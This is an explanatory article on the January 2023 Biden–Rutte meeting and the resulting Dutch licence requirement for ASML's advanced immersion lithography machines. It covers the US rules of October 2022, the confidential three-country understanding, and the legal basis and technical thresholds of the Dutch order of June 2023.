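# The January 2023 Biden–Rutte meeting and Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China

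## ASML's machines and the American rules of October 2022

On 17 January 2023 President Joe Biden met the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House. *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine* (Madhani and Corder, 2023) reported that Biden hoped to persuade the Netherlands to further limit China's access to advanced chip technology. Ten days later American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking tools. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for machines that print circuits onto silicon. From 1 September 2023 a Dutch order required it to get a government licence before exporting its most advanced "immersion" machines.

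### How a lithography machine works

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make each layer, a chip factory deposits a thin film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive substance, projects a pattern onto the coating, and then develops and etches the wafer to make the pattern permanent. The projection step is called lithography. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2022*, lithography machines send light through a blueprint of the pattern (the mask, or reticle), though the newest ones reflect light off it instead. Optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again. The simplest chips have around 40 layers and the most complex more than 150.

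The wavelength of a machine's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print the smallest features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and far more common, use 193- or 248-nanometre light. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets them print finer patterns than "dry" DUV machines, which have air in that gap.

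Even leading chipmakers use EUV only for the most critical layers of a chip and print most layers with DUV. ASML states that the most advanced chips require both EUV and immersion machines, while dry machines are enough for simpler products such as sensors. A chipmaker can also print finer patterns with a DUV machine by building up a single layer in several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. It is slow and expensive, but it lets factories make newer chips without EUV, which is why immersion machines became the next subject of dispute once EUV sales to China were blocked.

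### ASML's place in the market

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. In DUV, its main competitors are two Japanese firms, Canon and Nikon. Van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022), in *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, put ASML's share of the market for advanced DUV machines at 95% and Nikon's at 5%. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for the main projection machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

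China had no domestic substitute for the Dutch machines. Its most advanced lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, sold only dry DUV machines, and CSIS judged them more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese models in the chips they could make. A Chinese chipmaker that lost access to Dutch machines could turn only to Japan. American companies were strong in most other chipmaking equipment but did not make comparable lithography machines, so any plan to keep the Dutch ones out of China needed the Dutch government's consent.

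ASML had a good deal of money at stake. BNN Bloomberg's *ASML sales forecast beat estimates amid strong chip demand* gives China's share of the company's 2021 revenue as 15%, or about €2.8 billion. ASML's total sales rose from €18.6 billion in 2021 to €21.2 billion in 2022, and the number of lithography systems it sold rose from 309 to 345. It booked revenue for 81 immersion machines in each year, and for 40 EUV machines in 2022.

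ASML's regional figures for 2022 give only an upper limit on its sales to China. Customers in Asia bought €18.6 billion worth of machines and services. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for about €14.1 billion of that, or 66.8% of the company's worldwide sales. This leaves roughly €4.5 billion, a fifth of worldwide sales, for China, Japan and the rest of Asia combined. Van der Lugt and van der Putten cite a much higher Chinese share, 34%, but their figure covers only the first quarter of 2022. They also note that the DUV business brought in €5.4 billion in 2020, almost €4 billion of it from the advanced types, and helped to pay for developing the next generation of machines.

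### The EUV machine that never shipped

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed product abroad. Governments require one for many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials may grant the application, so a licence requirement is not itself a ban. In the Netherlands, the national government decides, within a legal framework common to the European Union. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter of 1 December 2022 that officials assess each application separately, considering the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022).

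EUV machines already needed a licence because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that keeps a common list of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a particular export, but changing the list requires every member's consent. CSIS reports that Russia, a member under heavy export controls since its invasion of Ukraine, has made clear that it will veto any revision.

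The list covers lithography machines whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or which can print features of 45 nanometres or less. EUV machines qualify. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they fail the first test. They arguably meet the second, since the industry analyst Dylan Patel has noted that they and some older machines can print below 45 nanometres with multiple patterning. But the formula that governments must use for this test leaves out multiple patterning, and on that basis CSIS concluded that the list gave the Dutch government power over EUV machines only.

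In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the buyer, but Nikkei and other outlets identified it as SMIC, China's largest specialist chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* is the main account of what followed, and it relies heavily on unnamed sources. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The de minimis rule allowed the United States to claim control over many high-technology products shipped to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25% of their value. Two sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department had audited the EUV machine, and one said its American content fell short of the threshold.

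The United States could then only try to persuade the Dutch. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, according to three sources, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Rutte in person to stop the sale. Pompeo told reporters in The Hague on 3 June that allies should not "endanger our shared security interest", but did not mention chip equipment.

Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019. (One trade report dates the visit to 2018, but that must be wrong because the visit came six weeks after Pompeo's trip.) A former American official told Reuters that Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and that Rutte received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. Reuters could not determine whether President Donald Trump raised the sale himself.

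A public database of the Dutch foreign ministry showed that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that no new licence followed in the eight weeks during which the ministry would normally consider a renewal. Rutte's visit fell within those eight weeks. ASML did not ship the $150 million machine. The timing of the visit fits Reuters' judgement that American pressure appeared to have worked, but does not prove it, and the Dutch government declined to discuss the case. Van der Lugt and van der Putten write that American lobbying led the Dutch to "revoke" licences, but the database shows only that the licence expired and the government did not replace it.

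### The rules of 7 October 2022

ASML went on shipping DUV machines to China. Then, on 7 October 2022, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls issued a sweeping new set of restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Some of it dealt with finished chips and supercomputers. The part that concerned toolmakers depended on what a Chinese factory produced. A factory crossed the line if it made any of the following:

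- logic chips, which process information, at a "node" (a generation of manufacturing technology) of 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, the memory that supplies a processor with data, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less (half the distance between repeating features);
- NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

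Anyone supplying such a factory with any item under American jurisdiction now needed a licence, even for ordinary equipment that older factories also use. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, which made 14-nanometre chips in some plants and 28-nanometre chips in others. The 28-nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose American tools, but the 14-nanometre plants could not expect to buy anything.

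A separate list covered eleven types of specialised equipment that needed a licence for any factory in China, whatever it made. All eleven were deposition tools, which lay down thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. In both cases the Bureau of Industry and Security would apply a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. If a factory's foreign owner had its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of friendly countries, officials would instead decide case by case.

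The rules also restricted "US persons", a category that includes American citizens, residents and companies. From 12 October they needed a licence to ship equipment to a factory over the thresholds, to help others ship it, or to service it there, even if the equipment was outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer working for a foreign toolmaker could no longer repair a foreign machine at SMIC's 14-nanometre plant without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which it said made it too hard to tell which chips would end up in weapons programmes.

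These rules did not stop lithography machines from leaving the Netherlands. Van der Lugt and van der Putten describe the rules as focusing on lithography and deposition, but the list of specialised equipment contains no lithography machines. The broader control on supplies to advanced factories did little to restrict ASML's exports, because it applied only to items under American jurisdiction, and a Commerce Department audit had apparently found that even an EUV machine contained too little American content to fall under that jurisdiction.

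Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive, reached the same conclusion in the quarterly results that ASML (2022) published on 19 October. He said that on an initial assessment the restrictions "do not amend the rules governing lithography equipment" shipped from the Netherlands, and that he expected only a limited direct effect on the company's shipments in 2023. ASML still had to keep American parts and American staff away from advanced Chinese factories unless it had a licence. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that the measures affected Dutch firms indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and personnel.

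### What Washington needed from its allies

In its announcement of the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau wrote that it had briefed and consulted close allies, but it went ahead without them. CSIS offers two explanations. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so delay would have let them buy more, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear a burden it had not accepted itself.

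By acting alone, the United States risked having Dutch and Japanese companies replace American suppliers in China, which trade officials call backfilling. These companies had largely stayed out of the kinds of equipment that American firms dominated, because developing rival products would have cost billions for a small and unprofitable share of the market. With the Americans barred from advanced Chinese factories, a company that developed a replacement would have those customers to itself, and could later use the profits to challenge American firms elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are rough guesses, and the second looks optimistic for machines that nobody outside the United States yet made. Still, Washington had reason to worry even if replacement took longer.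 Schreinemacher reminded the Tweede Kamer that, besides ASML, other Dutch companies built machines essential to other steps of chipmaking.

Washington needed its allies to promise not to backfill and to stop selling advanced lithography machines to China, a field in which the allies held the stronger position and the United States had little to withdraw. CSIS inferred both aims from the structure of the market and the design of the October rules, since the American government had not published its requests. Japan had to be part of any such arrangement because a ban that bound only ASML would probably have benefited Nikon, which was already promoting its machines in China as free of American technology, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten.

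The second aim predated the rules. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI policy, recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan towards a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, "particularly EUV and ArF immersion lithography equipment". (ArF stands for argon fluoride, the source of the 193-nanometre light.) The commission expected this to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips at scale. It also expected Chinese firms to struggle with chips at 16 nanometres and below, because it would be harder to repair or replace the machines they already had. In October 2022 the Commerce Department used the same 16-nanometre threshold for logic chips.

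The EUV part of that recommendation was easy to carry out because the Dutch had stopped licensing those machines for China in 2019. Restricting immersion machines was harder because they were not on the Wassenaar list, Russia could block their addition, and the American rules did not cover them. To stop their export to China, the Dutch government would have to impose its own control.

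## The talks, the White House meeting and the understanding of 27 January 2023

### The Dutch position in late 2022

American officials wanted more than a ban on EUV sales well before they issued the October 2022 rules. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, went to the Netherlands in June 2022 to discuss new controls with the government and ASML, according to Rem Korteweg's chapter on the Netherlands in Allen's *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), a CSIS essay collection. In late October Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, said he expected a deal with allies soon. AJOT, a transport journal, then carried a Bloomberg report that Estevez would visit the Netherlands in November with Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said Washington wanted ASML to stop selling a wider range of machines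 to China, but they did not expect the trip to settle the matter.

China was lobbying the Dutch too. At the G20 summit on 15 November, President Xi Jinping urged Rutte to oppose the "politicization" of trade. Three days later, the newspaper NRC published an interview with Schreinemacher, the trade minister. "The Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one," she said, in the translation printed in The Japan Times. The South China Morning Post described this as the first time Dutch officials had set out their position in public.

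On 22 November Schreinemacher told MPs that the Netherlands had to defend its economic interests as well as its security. She also argued against leaving the negotiation to the European Union. Bloomberg's *Dutch Resist U.S. Call to Ban More Chip Equipment Sales to China* (2022) quoted her as saying that if the Dutch put the issue "in an EU basket", they might end up having given away their DUV machines.

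Korteweg says Estevez and Chhabra made their trip that month. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had expected mainly an exchange of views, as Abdeddaïm (2022) reported in *Washington Wants the Dutch to Bend Over Semiconductor Sales to China*. Korteweg thinks the trip was probably also preparation for the meeting between Biden and Rutte.

MPs wanted to know what the government was negotiating. In her letter to the Tweede Kamer of 1 December, Schreinemacher declined to describe other countries' positions because the talks were confidential, but she did list the three aims that guided the cabinet's decisions on exports of chip technology:

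- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Schreinemacher wrote that the cabinet had adopted these guidelines, which Korteweg treats as new, on 18 December 2020 and had told parliament in confidence the same day. The Dutch therefore had a security policy for chip machines almost two years before the October 2022 rules.

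In October 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded in a strategy paper that ASML should not get a licence to ship EUV machines to China, partly because of an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner. The recommendation covered only EUV. Korteweg recalls from conversations at the time that officials in The Hague considered DUV less sensitive, and ASML argued in November 2020 that DUV was "trailing edge" technology, already sold all over the world.

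The three aims left open whether to restrict immersion machines, because the first and third could conflict. A restriction might keep Dutch equipment out of Chinese weapons production, which would serve the first aim. But it might also lead China to build its own machines, and the Dutch could then lose the technological lead that the third aim was meant to protect.

### Reports of an agreement in December

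On 8 December MPs attended a confidential briefing on the subject. The same day van Gerven (2022), writing in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, summarised a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands might bar sales of equipment able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below. That was close to the American threshold for logic chips. Bloomberg expected an announcement as early as January.

On 12 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people as saying that Japan and the Netherlands had "agreed in principle" to adopt at least some of the American measures (The Japan Times, 2022). In a longer version of the story, Malheiros (2022), *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in China chip curbs*, one of them said the Japanese government had had to overcome opposition from its own companies. The Dutch business daily Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement in a headline the same day.

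Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, confirmed that talks had taken place but did not confirm an agreement. He said he was pleased with the "candor, the substance and the intensity" of the talks (Reuters, *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back*, 2022). China filed a complaint against the American rules at the World Trade Organization the same day.

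Two Dutch MPs, Alexander Hammelburg and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, asked the government whether it had agreed to restrict exports. The trade and foreign ministers, Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022), replied on 20 December that they could not discuss confidential talks with partner countries. They wrote that they would inform parliament of any change of policy and that there was none at that moment. Their reply did not rule out an agreement in principle, because policy would change only when the government adopted new rules.

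### The meeting of 17 January

Biden received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on Friday 13 January, four days before he received Rutte. That Friday, Rutte told reporters in the Netherlands that he did not feel under pressure, and that his country was "a world player" in this field and could discuss it without talking in those terms. On television two days later, Schreinemacher said the October 2022 rules had changed the playing field, but the Americans could not expect that after two years of pressure "now we have to sign on the dotted line". But she also said Washington had "justified worries" about dependence on Asian chips and about their military use, according to Reuters' *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*.

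The best record of the meeting's public part is Figueroa Hernandez (2023), *Pool Reports of January 17, 2023*, by journalists who attended on behalf of the White House press corps. Reporters were in the Oval Office from 11:38 to 11:43, and Biden answered none of their questions. He told Rutte he looked forward to discussing "securing our supply chains". Rutte spoke mostly about Russia's war in Ukraine. He said the Netherlands intended to join the American and German effort to supply Ukraine with Patriot air-defence systems, and that he had discussed this with the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that morning.

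The list of participants reveals more about chips than anything the two leaders said on camera. The American side included Sullivan, Chhabra, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Rutte brought the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, his national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, and a foreign-ministry coordinator for "economic resilience and security". Neither Estevez nor Schreinemacher, the minister responsible for export licences, was on the list. The delegations had the expertise to discuss export controls, but the absence of two of the officials most closely involved suggests that nobody had planned to settle technical details that day.

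The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023) refers to the dispute only in its last sentence, in a phrase about "secure supply chains and critical technologies", and does not mention ASML, chips or China. Asked about Dutch concerns over the American chip restrictions, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, told reporters, "It did come up in their conversation." She had no details, and added that "we don't push any of our allies", according to a Reuters story in the International Business Times (2023).

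Rutte gave the only substantive account that evening, on the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur. "Step by step we will be able to reach a good outcome," he said. Reuters reported that he wanted Western countries to keep their lead in advanced chip technology and to prevent its military use in the wrong places, without disrupting supply chains for simpler products. He also said the Netherlands was talking to many countries, not just the United States.

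### What each side could offer or threaten

The Dutch could refuse, and American officials admitted that their own controls would weaken over time if allies did not join them. But Washington had a possible way around a refusal in its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology or software, however few American parts they contain. It had used the rule in 2020 to stop companies such as Samsung and TSMC from making chips for the Chinese firm Huawei. In October 2022 it extended the rule to more chips for China, but not to the machines that make them, as Swanson (2023) explained in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*.

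The United States could have closed that gap without Dutch consent. Van Gerven (2023), in *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion*, argued that this possibility left the Dutch little choice in the talks. The argument rests on reporting by Politico, and van Gerven names no official who made or received a threat to act without Dutch consent. Van Gerven also attributes a 25% threshold for American parts to the foreign direct product rule, but that threshold belongs to the de minimis rule. The Dutch had good reason to fear an extension of American controls after what had happened to Huawei's suppliers, but this does not prove that American negotiators threatened one.

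The October 2022 rules already gave Washington some control over ASML's American staff. Wennink complained that the limits on personnel caused "all kinds of issues for people and for companies". People familiar with the talks expected the Dutch and Japanese not to copy those limits, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023).

The Americans could also offer protection against competitors. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese, like the Americans, feared rivals would replace them if they left the Chinese market. Equal limits on Nikon would ease that fear for ASML.

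In December 2022 the US Commerce Department also put the Chinese competitor, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods to the organisations named on it. The department gave as its reason that SMEE had acquired American goods to support China's military modernisation. CSIS inferred that the listing had probably helped to win over the Dutch and Japanese, since SMEE would find it harder to obtain the light sources, mirrors and other foreign components it needed to catch up.

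Wennink doubted that such measures would hold China back for good. "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves," he told Bloomberg on 25 January. He said it would take time, "but ultimately they will get there", because the laws of physics were the same in China. ASML had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but the argument also pointed to a real difficulty for a government trying to preserve a technological lead.

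The immediate loss of revenue was a weaker objection. ASML estimated that the October 2022 rules could affect about 5% of its sales. It also said that even a total ban on sales to China would not change its outlook to 2030, because demand exceeded its production capacity and other customers would buy the machines. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, reported that the rules would affect 40% of its Chinese sales. The Diplomat (2023) put China's share of that company's revenue at 16%, so the loss would be roughly 6% of its total revenue.

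Chinese retaliation was harder to estimate, and the Dutch were more exposed to it than the Americans were. Van Gerven cites Politico reporting that the Dutch refused to sign an agreement that singled out China. Korteweg likewise writes that they preferred rules covering every destination, with officials judging each application separately. Such rules would still allow the government to refuse exports to China without naming it as the target.

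The two governments also disagreed about what counted as advanced technology. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, Dutch officials and ASML saw immersion machines as a previous generation of technology, while the US government considered anything that could benefit the Chinese military to be advanced.

Ukraine is a more doubtful source of leverage. Biden and Rutte discussed the war and export controls at the same meeting, and officials discussed both again on 27 January, but neither the readout nor the pool reports link the two. The Dutch government had already announced the €2.5 billion in extra support for Ukraine that Rutte mentioned at the White House, and he presented the Patriot offer as a joint effort with Germany. Only secondary sources connect Ukraine to the chip talks, and they do not describe a bargain. Korteweg writes that the Russian threat made unity with Washington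 a Dutch security interest. CSIS observed that the American response to the invasion had increased European confidence in the United States. The war may well have made the Dutch less willing to quarrel with their main ally, but this is not evidence that Washington made its help for Ukraine conditional on limits to ASML's sales.

### The understanding of 27 January

Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington on Friday 27 January for talks led by Sullivan. In The Hague that day, Rutte said he doubted that any result would be "very visible". When a reporter asked how ASML could apply restrictions it had not heard about, he replied that the government's communications with the company were private as well, according to *Dutch PM Rutte* (van den Berg, Sterling and Van Campenhout, 2023).

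Bloomberg reported the same day that the three governments had reached an agreement. In the version published by the South China Morning Post, *Joe Biden wins deal with Netherlands and Japan on China chip curbs*, unnamed sources said that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The sources expected no public announcement and thought the legal work could take months. One person familiar with the terms told Swanson that they included some restrictions on DUV machines.

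Officials speaking under their own names confirmed much less. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said the talks had covered emerging technologies and aid to Ukraine, but would not say whether there was a deal on chips (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). Biden said yes when asked whether the talks had dealt with a semiconductor agreement, but added that "a lot of it is private". The closest to an official confirmation came on 31 January, when Graves said, "We can't talk about the deal right now," and suggested that reporters ask the Dutch and Japanese (Alper and Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*).

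The day after the talks, ASML said it understood that governments had made "steps" towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, including but not limited to lithography (ASML, 2023). The governments still had to work out the measures and put them into law, and ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results. In February it wrote that the terms "remain confidential for now" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

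Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of CSIS published the most detailed reconstruction of the agreement on 1 March. Sources with knowledge of the agreement confirmed to them that it included restrictions on exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and a promise not to fill the gap left by American toolmakers. Allen and Benson also worked out which lithography equipment the restrictions probably covered.

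Allen and Benson reasoned that the agreement had to reach beyond EUV machines, which the Dutch were already blocking. That left immersion machines and two older kinds of DUV machine. They settled on immersion machines because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already singled them out, SMEE marketed the two older kinds itself, and a narrower restriction would be easier for other European countries to accept. They thought the agreement probably covered components too, and perhaps technical advice, though they called this more speculative.

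Their conclusion was broadly right, but Bloomberg's "at least some" was more accurate, because the Dutch order of June 2023 covered only the more advanced immersion machines. Allen and Benson were less accurate about the legal basis. They pointed to an article of the EU's export rules on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, which would have let the cabinet act without a vote in parliament, but the government announced in March that it would rely on public security instead.

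They attributed the secrecy mainly to China's record of using trade restrictions as punishment, since Beijing would have less reason to retaliate if the three governments said little. Rutte explained it only by calling the subject "sensitive". Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the governments still had details to work out. The word also suited the Dutch government, which had promised not to sign up to American rules, although CSIS did not give that as a reason.

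Allen and Benson noted that the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a decision to refuse certain licences by default. In WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, Clete Willems, an American trade lawyer, said it was unclear whether the allies would restrict their citizens' work in China or control ordinary equipment bound for advanced factories. He warned that without such measures the agreement might prove a "Pyrrhic victory".

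### How much the leaders can have decided

If the December reports were accurate, the Dutch had agreed in principle to new restrictions a month before Rutte visited the White House, and Bloomberg's sources had already named a likely threshold. To Korteweg, the visits by Kishida and Rutte looked like an American attempt to "choreograph" an agreement. On that reading, Biden and Rutte gave political backing to an agreement their officials had largely prepared.

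Schreinemacher's refusal to "sign on the dotted line" two days before the meeting does not rule this out. She was refusing simply to copy the American rules, and the Dutch could accept restrictions on immersion machines while insisting on their own wording and legal basis. Rutte's "step by step" remark after the meeting and the need for further talks ten days later both imply that some of this remained open.

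Nothing in the evidence suggests that Rutte went into the meeting opposed to new controls and came out in favour of them. But neither government has published a record of the private conversation, so the leaders may have removed an obstacle that their officials could not.

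## The Dutch export rules of 2023

### The letter of 8 March

The Dutch part of the January understanding began to emerge on 8 March 2023, when Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer in a letter that the cabinet would extend its export controls on chipmaking equipment for reasons of national and international security. She wrote that chips were of great strategic importance for future military and civilian uses. She added that exports of chipmaking equipment, including equipment that did not yet need a licence, could do more harm to security as the equipment grew more advanced.

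The new controls would cover "very specific" technologies in which the Netherlands had a leading position. Schreinemacher cited the most advanced immersion machines and deposition equipment as examples. She called the selection "surgical", meaning that it should not disrupt supply chains unnecessarily. The cabinet had also considered whether Dutch companies could still compete with foreign ones on equal terms.

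Schreinemacher did not mention China, ASML or the United States in the letter. The only foreign country she named was Russia. She referred to the negotiations only by writing that talks with "international partners" had also shown the need for new controls.

Eppink, an opposition MP, asked trade minister Schreinemacher why she had left out China. In her written answers of 11 April (Eppink and Schreinemacher 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*), she said that Dutch export policy was "country-neutral" and that officials would judge each application separately. When Eppink suggested that a clear dividing line would leave fewer grey areas, she replied that the risk of undesirable use could differ between two sales to the same country. This left the government free to treat a foreign-owned factory in China more leniently than a Chinese-owned one, as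 the Americans did and as CSIS had expected the Dutch to do.

Eppink also asked whether China could get the machines through intermediaries. Schreinemacher said officials could refuse a licence if they had reasonable doubts about where a machine would end up. She added that a buyer could not easily move such a large and complex machine. Staff from the Netherlands always had to help set it up, she said, and this help also required export licences.

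Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher would have preferred an international control because it would be more effective. The Netherlands planned to propose one in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose decisions the EU automatically adds to its own control list. But she told parliament the proposal had little chance, since Russia could block it, so the cabinet would also draw up a national list. Other EU countries could then adopt the Dutch controls, although she doubted that many would do so quickly. Few had chipmaking equipment of this kind, and no country had ever used the legal provision that allowed it to adopt another's controls.

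### The order of 30 June

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June, and the government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it a week later as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The order has seven short articles and a technical annex.

- **Article 1** defines the terms. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so a shipment from the Netherlands to Germany does not need a licence.
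- **Article 2** prohibits exports of the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the foreign trade minister.
- **Article 3** makes the exporter apply to Dutch Customs and name the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the equipment.
- **Article 4** allows the minister to attach conditions and restrictions to a licence.
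- **Article 5** allows the minister to withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied false or incomplete information, if the exporter broke the conditions, or if national foreign and security policy gives reason to do so.
- **Articles 6 and 7** set the starting date of 1 September 2023 and give the order its name.

Article 2 gives the minister the power to grant licences, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) correctly explained. Another firm, Mayer Brown, wrote in *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) that Customs could grant them. The last ground for withdrawal in Article 5 is broad enough that an exporter can lose a licence without having done anything wrong.

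The ministry expected companies to submit 24 applications when the order took effect and 20 a year after that. It estimated their administrative costs at €188,000 to €334,000 initially and €20,000 to €54,000 a year afterwards. The number of applications does not show how many machines the ministry expected companies to export, because one licence can cover several. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), for example, concerns a single licence for shipments of two immersion models in 2023. The government had partly revoked that licence, which affected "a small number of customers in China".

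That licence also shows that the order was not an automatic ban. When the order was published, Bits&Chips wrote in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that everyone expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers.

The order lacks two of the American restrictions. It does not stop Dutch citizens from working for advanced Chinese chip factories, and it does not control exports of ordinary equipment to those factories. The trade lawyer Clete Willems had warned about both gaps. But the order does cover parts, software and technical knowledge for the listed machines, so a Dutch company cannot avoid it by exporting a machine's components or design instead.

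### Public security as the legal basis

The order is based on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. This article lets a member state restrict exports of dual-use goods that are not on the EU list, either "for reasons of public security" or to protect human rights (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4 instead.

Article 4 requires a licence when goods may be intended for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, missiles, or military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 9 lets a government list a type of machine and require a licence for every customer outside the EU, without any evidence about the customer's plans. Article 9 therefore better suited a policy that did not name China.

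Using Article 9 also made the controls more public. A government that uses it must give the European Commission its reasons and a description of the goods, and the Commission must publish the measure. The Dutch therefore could not keep the list of controlled equipment secret, as they could with the January understanding.

Like Article 4, Article 9 did not require a vote in parliament, because an existing Dutch decree allowed the minister to use it by ministerial order. ASML had believed that parliament would have to pass new laws.

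In the explanatory note to the order, Schreinemacher wrote that advanced chips could make a "crucial contribution" to certain military applications, and that others could use them to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. She added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not say what they were.

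Other member states could not immediately require licences for goods on the Dutch list. Article 10 of the regulation allows this only after the Commission has published the list, and only if the state requiring the licence warns the exporter of a possible threat to public security or human rights. The Commission published its first collection of national lists on 20 October 2023, seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect, according to the University of Liège (2023). It included the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing and other technologies (WTTL's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists*).

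An EU-wide requirement took effect on 15 November 2025 as part of an update to the EU control list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update included items that the member states supported but on which the international control groups had failed to reach unanimity. One of the new entries repeats the Dutch test for lithography machines (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

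### Which lithography machines needed a licence

The order covers any lithography machine whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. EUV machines meet that description, but they already needed a licence under the EU list. For machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, the order sets two conditions, and a machine needs a licence only if it meets both:

- it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, according to a set formula;
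- its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less.

The formula for the first condition is:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. A wider cone prints finer detail. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water raises that limit, and ASML's immersion machines reach 1.35. K stands for everything else that affects how fine a pattern the machine can print, such as how it illuminates the mask. A lower K means a finer pattern, and the theoretical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25.

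The Dutch order sets K at 0.25. For an immersion machine, this gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres, well below the 45-nanometre limit. For a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, the result is 51.9 nanometres, so the machine does not need a licence.

The EU list also had a limit of 45 nanometres, but it set K at 0.35. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) gives that value, and the entry still had it in November 2025. With K at 0.35, the result for an immersion machine is 50.0 nanometres, just over the limit. The Dutch kept the limit and changed K, which brought immersion machines under control.

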